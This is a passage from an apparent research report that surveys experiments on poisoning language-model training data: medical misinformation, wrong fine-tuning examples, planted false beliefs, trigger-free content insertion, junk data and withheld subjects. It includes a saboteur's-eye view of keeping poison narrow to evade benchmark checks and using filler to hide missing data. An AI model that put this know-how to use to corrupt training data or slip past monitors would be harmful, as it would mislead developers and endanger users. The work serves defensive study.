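In *Medical Large Language Models Are Vulnerable to Data-Poisoning Attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) put false text into pretraining data. The New York University team used the Pile, the public text collection on which Ye and colleagues tested their mixing laws. TechSpot reports that they chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5% of the documents in the Pile referred to these topics. The team used GPT-3.5 to write plausible false articles, then replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of the three fields with them.

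Models trained on the altered collection produced more misinformation about the targeted topics and more harmful content about other medical subjects.

The team then lowered the share of misinformation in the training data. Tangermann, in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, quotes their result for vaccines, where replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens led to "a 4.8 percent increase in harmful content". This took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate. TechSpot reports that at the same share, 0.001%, over 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. Models trained on clean data also give some wrong answers, so the 4.8% increase is a better measure of the false articles' effect than the 7% rate.

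This effect is larger than one would expect from competition between true and false text. If the 60 topics were equally common, each would appear in about 0.075% of the documents, and a dose of 0.001% would be little more than 1% of the text on one topic. Perhaps sound articles about vaccines rarely mention the particular false claims, so the false articles faced little direct competition. For a larger model trained on two trillion tokens, the team estimated that an attacker would need 40,000 articles. That estimate assumes that the damage depends on the share of false text, whereas Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor needs a roughly fixed number of documents.

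The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. This is more worrying than the MMLU result because these benchmarks test the field the attackers targeted. In Tian and Rizoiu's summary of the experiment, clinicians judged whether each passage was harmful without knowing which model had written it. A model can apparently answer medical exam questions correctly and still write dangerous advice. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review for clinicians, cites research of this kind to argue that benchmark scores cannot be the main evidence of safety.

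The New York University team found a check that worked much better. Their program picked out the medical terms in a model's answer and checked the relationship between them against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of verified relationships such as which drug treats which disease. According to NYU Langone, the university's medical centre, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models almost as fast as they produced it. That figure does not include false alarms on sound answers. The method also needs a trusted database, and it checks individual statements, not the quality of longer reasoning. A consortium could build something similar for known software vulnerabilities, but probably not for a science whose basic facts are still in dispute.

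### Wrong examples in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning lets researchers control the exact share of wrong examples. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in each of four fields: code, finance, health and law. The share of correct examples ranged from 10% to 90%. The wrong examples were all obviously wrong in code, and either obviously or subtly wrong in the other fields. Another language model then rated the answers to 100 new questions in each field.

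The paper is inconsistent about the effect of small amounts of incorrect data. According to the abstract, 10–25% incorrect data "dramatically" degrades performance in the field, but according to the results section, the effect is insignificant. Both statements are based on ratings given in the appendix. The table below uses those ratings to show the percentage of answers that the rating model considered poor or dangerous.

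| Wrong examples | Code | Finance, obvious errors | Finance, subtle | Health, obvious | Health, subtle | Law, obvious | Law, subtle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 75% | 29 | 58 | 6 | 56 | 22 | 41 | 10 |
| 90% | 49 | 85 | 67 | 77 | 84 | 90 | 85 |

The ratings support the results section. Models trained on data with 10% or 25% wrong examples gave almost no bad answers. The original GPT-4o gave bad answers 4% of the time in code and never elsewhere, so these amounts of wrong data made no clear difference.

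The abstract's claim may refer to the best answers. The original model gave "excellent" finance answers 89 times out of 100, but only 16 times after fine-tuning with 10% obviously wrong examples. In law the figure fell from 78 to 9. The errors probably did not cause most of this. In finance, the figure was 14 with 25% wrong examples and 17 with 50%, so raising the share of errors from 10% to 50% made almost no difference. Fine-tuning may simply have taught the model a plainer style. Ouyang and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on entirely correct examples, which would have shown how much of the drop was due to the errors.

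Even when half the examples were wrong, at most 10% of the answers were bad. A model that copied the frequencies in its fine-tuning data would have answered badly about half the time. GPT-4o had already learned these subjects in pretraining, and that knowledge seems to have outweighed the errors until wrong examples were a clear majority. A joint model trained on false reports from the start would lack this protection.

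Subtle errors look less harmful than obvious ones in most of the table, but this may be partly because the rating model missed subtle errors in the answers. A human reviewing a member's contribution would also find subtle errors hard to spot.

Very high proportions of subtly wrong data also affected the model outside the targeted field. When 90% of the legal examples were subtly wrong, 46.5% of the model's answers to unrelated moral questions were harmful. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training on bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. In finance and law, the rate of harmful answers fell to zero once half the examples were correct, and wrong code had no such effect at any proportion. So a saboteur who used too much wrong data might expose the attack, but a moderate amount would probably not produce this warning sign.

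### False beliefs and lost skills

An older experiment, *Unveiling Imitation Learning* (Cho, 2024), tested a broader range of skills. Cho collected about 20,000 questions on science, common sense, reasoning and programming. Most questions had both a correctly reasoned answer and a false answer with an invented justification. Cho fine-tuned two 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama on mixtures of these answers that ranged from entirely true to entirely false.

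The newer version, Llama 2, averaged 57.0% across 16 benchmarks when all the answers in its training data were true. The average fell to 55.8% when a quarter of the answers were false, 54.1% when half were, and 45.7% when all were. The damage varied widely between tests. When all the answers were false, the model's score on a test of mathematical problems fell from 32.9% to 23.3%, while its score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, fell by less than one percentage point.

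This damage showed clearly on MMLU, where the score fell from 57.5% to 54.4% when a quarter of the answers were false, and to 19.7% when all of them were. Unlike Tian and Rizoiu's planted facts, Cho's false answers covered many subjects, and most came from multiple-choice questions like those in MMLU. A saboteur who wants to avoid detection therefore has reason to limit the errors to a few subjects and keep them unlike the benchmark questions.

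A score of 19.7% is also below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. To do worse than chance, a model must still retain some information about which answer is right. Much of the apparent loss of knowledge was therefore a learned tendency to choose wrong answers, and Cho recovered most of the lost performance by retraining the model on correct answers.

These results are only limited evidence about lost skill. The largest losses came from amounts of wrong data that no consortium would accept from one member, and the tests mostly had short answers. The fall in code quality that Ouyang and colleagues found is more relevant to cyber defence, but it was small until at least half the examples were wrong. Krestnikov's small mathematics models also solved fewer problems after training on consistent errors, and they were trained from scratch, so they had no earlier knowledge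 to protect them. None of these researchers mixed a realistic share of wrong material about a complex skill into a large model's pretraining data and then tested that skill.

### Planted beliefs and planted content

Safety researchers sometimes plant false facts in a model to see how it would behave if it believed them. They write many documents that treat a false fact as true, and fine-tune the model on them. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to create a model that would believe any fact placed in a marked part of its prompt, meaning that it would act as if the fact were true.

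They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 40 false facts, with 1, 10, 100 or 500 documents about each, and then tested it on new false facts placed in the prompt. The original model accepted these facts, without attributing them to the prompt, in 8% of its answers. The share rose to 21% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500, so extra documents mostly stopped helping after about 100. Increasing the number of facts had a larger effect. In another experiment, belief on simple questions rose from 65% with 100 training facts to 86% with 10,000. These figures measure how readily a model accepts a fact it is given, not how many documents it takes to plant a fact through training alone.

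For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger also planted one fact directly in each model, using 10,000 documents about it. Scores on three benchmarks, including MMLU, stayed within the normal range of variation. But these models largely lost the ability to tell real people, places and things from invented ones, which none of the benchmarks measured.

The planted beliefs were also hard to detect in the model's internal activity. The researchers used a tool that translates this activity into words, and counted words such as "false" and "incorrect". The count was high when the model processed a false statement it had not learned, and low when it had been trained to believe the statement. A monitor that looks for such internal signs of falsehood would probably miss a false statement the model has fully absorbed.

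*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) planted a different kind of content with far less data. It made models insert a chosen year, animal, place or name into poems and stories, without any special trigger phrase. With ten poisoned examples among 1,000 sound ones, 12 models inserted the chosen content in 38.8% of outputs on average. In the most effective set-up for each model, 11 of the 12 exceeded 70%. The chosen content appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers to other tasks, and scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one point.

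Sun and colleagues tested whether a word appeared, not whether the poem or story was any worse, so their result does not show that ten examples could ruin a skill. Their 1,000 sound examples came from other tasks, so the attacker had supplied every fine-tuning example for the targeted task. A member that supplies all the fine-tuning examples for a specialised task could likewise influence how the model performs it with very few examples.

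### Whether later training repairs the damage

A joint model usually goes through further training after it has trained on any one member's data. If that later training removed the errors, sabotage during pretraining would be much less dangerous.

Further training on unrelated text does not seem to repair a poisoned model. Tian and Rizoiu trained poisoned models for 2,048 more steps on geography text that left out the affected countries. The models named the false capital for 121 of 165 prompts before this training and 146 afterwards. TechSpot reports that instruction tuning (a form of supervised fine-tuning) did not solve the problem in the medical experiment either.

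True statements about the same facts work better, but a model can seem repaired when it isn't. In one version of the capitals experiment, false statements entirely replaced the true ones. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, which any ordinary check would count as a success. But their accuracy in the guessing game was 10.8%, below the 12.5% expected from chance, while control models that received the same correction scored 88.4%. The poisoned models had played well before the correction, so the correction caused a failure that the falsehoods alone had not.

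When the false statements had been added to the true ones, which is closer to how a pooled corpus would work, the model kept most of its ability, and game accuracy fell from 88.8% before correction to 82.7% after. Both results come from three runs with one small model. In Llama and Gemma, the same kind of correction also harmed models that had never seen a false statement, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the poison from that of the extra training.

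## Experiments with low-quality data

Low-quality text may only waste part of the training budget, or it may do active harm, leaving the model worse than if the engineers had deleted the text and trained on the rest. A consortium can make up for wasted training by paying for more, but active harm is harder to repair. In the experiments so far, random noise mostly wastes training, while some repetitive text and some text full of unlearnable detail do active harm. There is much less evidence that the harm stays within one subject.

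### Random noise

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, pretrained copies of GPT-2, a small early language model, on web text mixed with random tokens. When noise made up 5% of the data, the loss on clean text rose by 0.2%. At 20% noise it rose by about 1%, and the gap was smaller between models that had processed equal amounts of clean text. Average accuracy on four text-classification tests was 71.3% with 20% noise and 71.2% with none.

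Their explanation is that noise looks nothing like real text, so a model can learn what tends to follow gibberish without changing what it predicts after a normal sentence. However, loss did not fully measure the damage. A different kind of noise raised the loss by less but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points in one of two test set-ups.

Low-quality data does less harm to larger models. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text and added either random strings of letters or extra web pages with their words shuffled. Both additions hurt a model with 15 million parameters. At 330 million parameters, the random strings did less harm, and after enough training the model did better with the shuffled pages than without them, even when they were twice the volume of the original text. A shuffled page still shows which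 words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". Mohri and colleagues expect false statements to be the exception and to harm larger models too.

They also found that unfiltered web text eventually beat five filtered versions of it. They estimate that filtering the full web collection would keep helping until training used about 10³⁰ computing operations, roughly 2,000 times as many as the largest training runs they cite, so a consortium still has reason to filter.

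Noise can also make a training run fail. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, trained models with up to 5.2 billion parameters and counted how often the loss shot up and stayed high. None of their runs on clean data with the same settings failed this way. With the most disruptive noise they found, a deep model with 2.5 billion parameters failed in 15% of runs when 5% of the tokens were noise. Larger models failed more often, so the reassuring results from GPT-2 may not apply to them. Zhang and colleagues did not use one common stabilising technique, so other set-ups may be less fragile.

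A saboteur would gain little from such a failure, because it is obvious and ruins the model for every subject. Engineers could also distinguish it from a failure caused by setting the learning rate too high (the learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters), because certain values inside the network rose to a different level in the runs with bad data.

### Repetition

Repeated text can do harm out of proportion to its share of the data. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on educational web pages. In each run, 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once, and the other 10% came from a smaller set of documents that were repeated.

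At the most damaging number of repeats, the largest model did only as well as a model trained without repetition on 67% of the computing power, so repetition effectively wasted a third of its computing budget. For the smallest model, the figure was 19%. The repeated tokens used only about 10% of the budget, so they did more harm than useless tokens would have. Loss rose by only 1.0% to 4.2% across the worst settings, but at this stage of training even a small improvement in loss takes a lot of computing power.

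The harm was greatest at an intermediate number of repeats, and smaller with very many copies of a few documents or a few copies of many. Chudnovsky and colleagues suggest that a model uses some of its limited capacity to memorise the repeated documents, which reduces its general ability. They measured loss on general web text, so their results do not show whether repeating documents about one subject would reduce performance on that subject most. Exact copies are also among the easiest data for a consortium to remove, although near-copies and reworded templates are often missed.

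### Junk that resembles knowledge

The largest losses come from text that looks like useful knowledge but contains facts too rare for a model to learn. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) invented people and gave each a short biography with details such as a birth date, a university and an employer. Because they had generated every fact, they could calculate how much information a model had stored. Models stored about two bits per parameter when trained on each fact 1,000 times, and about one bit when trained on each fact 100 times. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.

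They then mixed one part useful biographies with seven parts junk. The junk consisted of biographies of people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so large that the model would usually never see the same person twice. They trained the model for eight times as long so that it still saw each useful fact 100 times. The model still stored as little as a twentieth of the useful information it had stored without junk, so the junk did more harm than just taking up training time.

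The table compares each model with one trained on every useful fact 100 times and on no junk. The last column gives the results when a special token marked the start of each useful biography.

| Times the model saw each useful fact | Useful information stored, with junk | With junk and a label |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 50% |
| 300 | 33% | 100% |
| 600 | 67% | – |
| 1,000 | 77% | – |

The model in the last row received 80 times as much training as the junk-free model and still did not match it. But when the junk described only 1,000 people, repeatedly and in varied wording, it did no harm. This fits the finding of Chudnovsky and colleagues that extreme repetition does less damage than moderate repetition.

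These results help explain why random noise does so little harm. A model can easily separate gibberish from English, but it can't tell from a biography whether the person will come up again. Allen-Zhu and Li give the serial numbers of random products as a real example of junk. In security text, long lists of one-off file identifiers might have a similar effect.

The experiment has two limits as a guide to joint models. Junk made up seven-eighths of the training tokens, a share no member could supply across a whole corpus, though one might in a narrow subject. The junk and the useful text were also both biographies, so the experiment could not show whether junk about one subject reduces what a model learns about another. The label's success suggests that junk interferes less with learning from text the model can distinguish from it. If so, the damage might fall mainly on sound text that resembles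 the junk, which would make the harm more targeted than that from other kinds of low-quality data.

### Source labels as a remedy

The label worked even though the model was not told which biographies were useful. The model learned during training that labeled text contained facts worth storing. Labeling the junk instead also worked. For real web data, Allen-Zhu and Li suggest putting the domain name, such as wikipedia.org, at the start of each document.

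Tests on real web text support this, although the gains are smaller. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) found that labelling documents with their web addresses made training more efficient. Scrambled addresses worked as well as readable ones, so the labels only need to show which documents belong together. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found no noticeable benefit from labels for quality or topic, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that these labels help if they are detailed enough. A model trained on 80 billion tokens with detailed subject labels did better than one trained on 100 billion tokens without labels.

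A consortium could do this with little extra work if it recorded the source of each document, as the ROOTS team did for the sources its communities chose. Labelling each dataset seems safer than labelling each member, because one member might contribute both excellent archives and filler. Labels can only help the model make better use of the sound text it has, so they cannot replace good reports that a member never supplied.

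### "Brain rot" from trivial text

In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of trivial text on models that were already trained. They continued the pretraining of four such models on posts from Twitter/X, then gave each model a short round of instruction tuning. Their main junk set contained short, very popular posts, and the control set contained long posts that nobody had liked, shared or answered. Each set had 1.22 million tokens, compared with the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3, and training made three passes through it.

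The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, which the model answered after reasoning step by step. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in long texts. The risk score measures how far a model complies with harmful requests, so a higher score is worse.

| Test | Original model | 0% junk (control) | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
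| ARC-Challenge | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| RULER | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Risk score | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |

With 20% junk data, the scores barely differed from the control's. With only junk data, the model lost 14.9 points on science questions and 18.7 on long texts. The other models lost 3.9 to 6.7 points on the science questions. On long texts, the smallest model lost 20.2 points, but Qwen3 4B lost only 0.8.

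The harm spread well beyond the subjects of the posts. The junk-trained Llama gave most of its wrong answers without reasoning first. Short posts may have taught it to be brief, but length does not explain all of the harm. The gap on science questions was 16.6 points when Xing and colleagues selected posts by popularity alone, compared with 10.0 when they selected by length alone.

The measured damage also depends on the control. The model scored 72.1 on the science questions after training on long posts, but 66.6 after the same amount of training on ordinary web pages. Junk therefore lowered the score by 14.9 points compared with long posts and by 9.4 points compared with web pages.

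A second junk set is closer to what a consortium would call low quality. A language model selected its posts for clickbait, exaggerated claims or little substance. Training on these posts alone lowered the science score from 76.6 to 67.7, but replacing a fifth of them with better posts eliminated the loss.

Further training repaired only part of the damage from the popular posts. After instruction tuning on 50,000 examples, which contained almost five times as many tokens as the junk, the best repaired models were still 17.3 points below the original on science questions and 9 points below on long texts. Some of that gap had another cause, because the control model had also fallen below the original. Cutting the learning rate to one-tenth reduced the difference between junk and control on long texts from 18.7 points to 4.3.

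No independent team appears to have published a replication by December 2026. Mohri and colleagues reported results in 2026 that suggest the opposite, but they mixed junk with ordinary text from the start of training and let the model keep learning from both. The two studies are compatible if junk does most of its damage when it comes last and is not mixed with ordinary text. Members of a joint model should therefore worry more about who supplies the data for the final stages of training than about trivial text in the pretraining pool.

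### Machine-generated text

A member could also fill its contribution with text written by a language model. *Model collapse* is the decline that can occur when each generation of models trains on the previous one's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that rare content disappears first. Suppose one incident report in a million describes an unusual intrusion method. Even a model that had learned the frequencies perfectly would have a 90% chance of never mentioning the method in 100,000 reports. If the method never appeared, the next model could not learn it from those reports.

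In one experiment, a model with 125 million parameters was trained on Wikipedia text and then generated a replacement for that text, which was used to train the next model. Performance fell over the generations, but only slightly when a random 10% of the original text was kept each time.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) made the same comparison with small models pretrained on children's stories. The loss rose with every generation when machine-written stories replaced the earlier data, but it stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the original ones. They also proved that, for a simple linear model, the error has an upper limit if the data accumulate.

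Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse*, finding that adding more data could stop improving a model when as little as 1% of the training data was synthetic. The two results can both be true, because a model's error can stay below a limit and still stop falling. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) also warns about small proportions of synthetic data, but cites proof that training stays stable when a high enough share of the data is real.

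A consortium that trains one model would go through only one round of this process, and in a single round the style of the generated text matters a great deal. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that a mixture of one-third machine-rephrased web text and two-thirds natural text could reach the same loss five to ten times faster than natural text alone. Training only on machine-written textbooks gave notably higher loss in many fields. A rule against all machine-generated text would therefore exclude useful material.

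Collapse can also occur inside a specialist field. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) studied it in medicine. Its experiments included training four generations of a small model on radiology reports. As its title indicates, the contamination reduced the variety of disease in the records and made diagnosis less reliable. In cyber defence, the equivalent would be losing unusual attacks, which a benchmark of common attacks would not test.

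### Low quality as a targeted weapon

Low-quality data alone looks like a poor way to weaken a model in one chosen field. Noise is easy to filter, and trivial text did its clearest damage when it made up most of a late training stage. It also harmed reasoning and safety, where ordinary tests would reveal the damage.

Filler is more promising for a saboteur because it can hide missing data. In the earlier example, one member supplies 40 billion of the 100 billion tokens on cyber defence. If its text is worthless but otherwise harmless, the harm comes from the missing reports, because the model learns from only the other 60 billion tokens, as it would if the member had withheld its data. But cyber defence would still make up 1% of the corpus by token count, so the engineers would have no obvious reason to look for more.

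If the filler resembled real knowledge, as in the biography experiment, it could do more harm than withholding the data. The size of this extra harm is unknown, because none of these experiments put junk about one subject into a large, mixed pretraining corpus and then compared the model's performance on that subject with its performance on others. It would also be hard to prove that a contributor added filler deliberately, since security archives contributed in good faith may contain plenty of it.

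## Experiments with missing or underweighted subjects

AI developers sometimes remove dangerous subjects, such as the biology of weapons, from a model's training data to prevent harmful use. A member that withheld its records on a subject would do much the same thing to a joint model, and tests of these filters give the clearest experimental evidence of the effect. Researchers usually train two models from scratch with the same design and number of training tokens, and remove the subject from only one model's data. The unfiltered model is a matched control, so a large difference between the two almost certainly comes from the missing text. The researchers also test the models on other subjects and try to restore the missing knowledge with further training.

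### Removing knowledge of biological threats

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by a mid-training phase of 50 billion tokens with extra scientific material. To find text related to biological threats, they used a language model to compile a list of 6,178 technical terms from 15,231 research papers. Their strict filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Their mild filter ran those documents through a small classifier and removed only those classified as relevant. In a test, the word list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but fewer than half of the documents it flagged were relevant.

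The questions used to test knowledge came from WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of harmless facts related to biological threats. One test showed the model four options, while the other scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare them. The measure of general ability was the average score on four standard benchmarks.

| Pretraining filter | Mid-training filter | Threat questions, options shown | Threat questions, options hidden | General ability |
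|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strict | Strict | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Mild | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Mild | Mild | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Mild | Strict | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did no better than guessing. When the options were shown, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance, perhaps because they had learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. On the original benchmark, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. A consortium that relied on multiple-choice tests could therefore underestimate how much its model was missing. General ability barely fell in one filtered model and rose slightly in the others, so measuring it would not have revealed the gap.

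O'Brien and colleagues also added false text to the mid-training data of a filtered model. They had a language model write false versions of research papers related to biological threats, expecting this to suppress the filtered model's knowledge of the subject further. It did not, and fine-tuning filtered models on the false papers often raised their scores on the threat questions. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text helped the models exploit weaknesses in the test, and that errors invented separately for each paper did not form a coherent false belief. This fits Krestnikov's finding that scattered errors do less harm than consistent ones.

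### Removing medicine

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical text from a collection of educational web pages and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared a filter that removed whole documents about medicine with one that removed individual medical tokens. The difference matters because many documents that aren't about medicine still contain some medical text. The document filter classed 18% of the documents as medical, but only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens.

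At 1.8 billion parameters, the model trained without medical documents predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents increased this reduction in equivalent computing power from a factor of about 30 to more than 7,000. Both factors grew with model size, because unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than filtered ones as they got larger.

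Withholding a member's archive is similar to document filtering, because the other members' text will still mention the subject in passing. The figure for token filtering is much larger, which suggests that a model learns a good deal from these passing mentions.

The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, but their scores in other sciences and the humanities did not noticeably fall. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology, the subject closest to medicine.

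The filtered models also gave fluent but false answers. When Rathi and Radford asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the model trained without medical documents answered that a cold typically occurs when the temperature is below 40°F. An auditor who finds such answers from a joint model therefore cannot assume that somebody supplied false text, because missing text can also cause them. These models were small, and a larger one might be more likely to answer "I don't know."

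### Narrow gaps in protein models

A saboteur might want to weaken only part of a field, as in the earlier example of attacks on power grids. The best test of such a narrow gap comes from protein language models, which process proteins as strings of letters. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Some filters removed every viral protein, and others removed only those of viruses that infect humans.

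Removing only some families of virus from the training data of a 650-million-parameter model caused damage largely within those families. Small removals could also do much of the damage of large ones. Removing the proteins of human-infecting viruses, 0.11% of the training data, raised the average loss on viral proteins by 0.102, while removing all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the data, raised it by 0.161. Much of this damage was to predictions for retroviruses (the family that includes HIV), which the unfiltered model predicted best.

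The damage again grew with model size. In one test, the models predicted how mutations affect a protein. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins.

These results support the idea that a member could confine damage to one field, though protein families are probably more separate than the branches of cyber defence. Maiwald and colleagues also trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance.

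### Knowledge from related subjects

A model can still learn some of the filtered material from text on related subjects. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Their weak filter removed only the articles classified as biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. Their strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

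The strictly filtered model was worse at predicting biology articles than the weakly filtered one, so the model had been learning some biology from articles on related subjects. Removing the biology articles also made the model somewhat worse at those related subjects. Both filtered models did slightly better than the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, because they had spent more of their training on them. Withholding data on one subject could therefore make a joint model look a little better overall.

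*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured how far the damage from removing one subject spreads to others. Glarou and Jaggi removed the 20% of a web corpus with the most medical content and trained models with up to a billion parameters. In the largest model, the loss on correct answers rose by 1.27 for medical questions, 0.44 for biology and only 0.03 for general subjects. A filter that broad probably also removed biology texts, which may account for some of the harm to biology.

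In cyber defence, other members would supply plenty of text on related subjects such as programming, networking and operating systems. The model would probably still be able to explain how a program can be attacked, but lack details found only in the withheld reports, such as how a particular group of intruders operates.

### The cost of restoring a subject

A consortium that discovers a gap can try to fill it with further training. Estimates of how much training this takes vary widely between experiments, partly because the experiments use different definitions of recovery.

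| Experiment | Model size | Removed subject | Test of recovery | Further training needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biological threats | Answers to questions | Resisted up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues, weak filter | 254 million | Biology | Loss on biology articles | 85 million tokens of biology |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | Loss on medical papers | 0.10 million tokens of medical papers |
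| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Loss on viral proteins | Under 1.4 billion tokens |

Glarou and Jaggi's figure is roughly the length of a novel, far too short to contain the facts of medicine. Their model may mostly have learned the vocabulary and style of medical papers, which would lower the loss without restoring much knowledge. Shilov and colleagues' training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so their repair took more than half as much biology text as the filter had removed.

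Even the larger amounts need little computing power. Maiwald and colleagues restored their largest model for $47 to $79, although the repair made it slightly worse at other proteins. They estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100.

But these prices apply only if the missing text is available, as it was to all four teams. O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the main obstacle for anyone trying to reverse a filter, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. A consortium could easily afford the computing power, but it would face the same obstacle because the member would still have the missing reports.

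Training on other material helps much less. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats. In the protein experiment, fine-tuning on laboratory data about non-viral proteins improved a filtered model's predictions of viral mutations, but it also improved the unfiltered model's. The gap in rank correlation between the two models narrowed only from about 0.12 to 0.09.

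A consortium can also give the model documents to consult. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. If the partners had even a few good reports on a missing subject, letting the model search them might help more than training on them.

### When a subject falls below a threshold

Most filters try to remove all the text on a subject, but a member might only reduce it. Gu and colleagues found that a small reduction can have a large effect. They mixed invented biographies with web text and tested how many of the details models memorized. A model with 410 million parameters memorized almost none when biographies made up 30% of the training data, but it memorized 80% when they made up 40%. A model with 70 million parameters began to learn the biographies only when they exceeded about 30% of the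 data.

Longer training barely helped below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the data, the smaller model saw each one about 3,000 times and still remembered almost none. Gu and colleagues explain this with the model's limited capacity, which training devotes to whatever reduces the total loss most. If a fact appears too rarely, the same capacity is worth more when spent on predicting web text. They derive a minimum frequency, f, for a model to learn a fact:

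f ∝ 1 / M^(α + 1)

Here M is the size of the model, and α describes how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. In the experiment, the exponent α + 1 was about 1.15, so a model ten times larger could learn facts that were about 14 times rarer. Tests of three families of released models on real facts showed a similar pattern. These tests used the popularity of Wikipedia pages as a proxy for how often each fact appears in training data.

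When a member withholds data, the effect on each fact depends on how close its number of mentions is to the threshold. Suppose a model needs to see a fact 70 times to learn it, and the pool mentions it 100 times. If a member withholds 40 of those mentions, only 60 remain, and the model may not learn the fact at all. If the pool mentions the fact 1,000 times, withholding 40 will make almost no difference. These numbers are invented, but they show why the damage would fall mainly on rare facts.

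A model is unlikely to lose its knowledge of a whole field at once. The biographies were equally common and equally easy to learn, whereas cyber defence includes both common and obscure facts, each with its own threshold. Gu and colleagues expect sharp changes to be less visible in such mixed data, though these changes may still occur for individual facts and procedures. They found the same kind of change when models learned to calculate the slope of a line, so the effect is not limited to memorised facts.

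Larger models lost more when the filters removed nearly all the text on a subject, but they should need fewer mentions to learn a fact. Losing an archive that no other partner can match could therefore badly damage a large joint model, but the damage could be small if other partners have even modest coverage of the same material.

Engineers can sometimes repair thin coverage by including fewer subjects and repeating each one more often. Gu and colleagues kept the biographies' share of the training data constant but used fewer people, so each biography appeared more often. When they kept 56% of the people, the model learned about 40% of the details, but when they kept 62.5%, it learned almost none. Adding short summaries of the facts also helped. In a test on real Wikipedia biographies, adding summaries amounting to 30% of the original text made the model learn 20 times as many facts. A consortium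 could use these methods on a few important subjects.

### The extra weight of late data

Text can affect a model more or less depending on when it appears in training. Engineers often keep the learning rate high for most of a run and then reduce it sharply near the end. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) notes that the loss falls unusually fast during this reduction, so specialised data used then can have a larger effect. In its experiments with mathematics text, the specialised data was 28 times as efficient when the learning rate was reduced over only the last 10% of training as when it was reduced over the whole run.

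Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, found that a data mixture rich in code helped most when placed at the point in training where a finished model best predicted the text it had seen. That point is not always the very end of training. They trained models with 610 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, including 5 billion from the code mixture, which they put into a different tenth of training each time.

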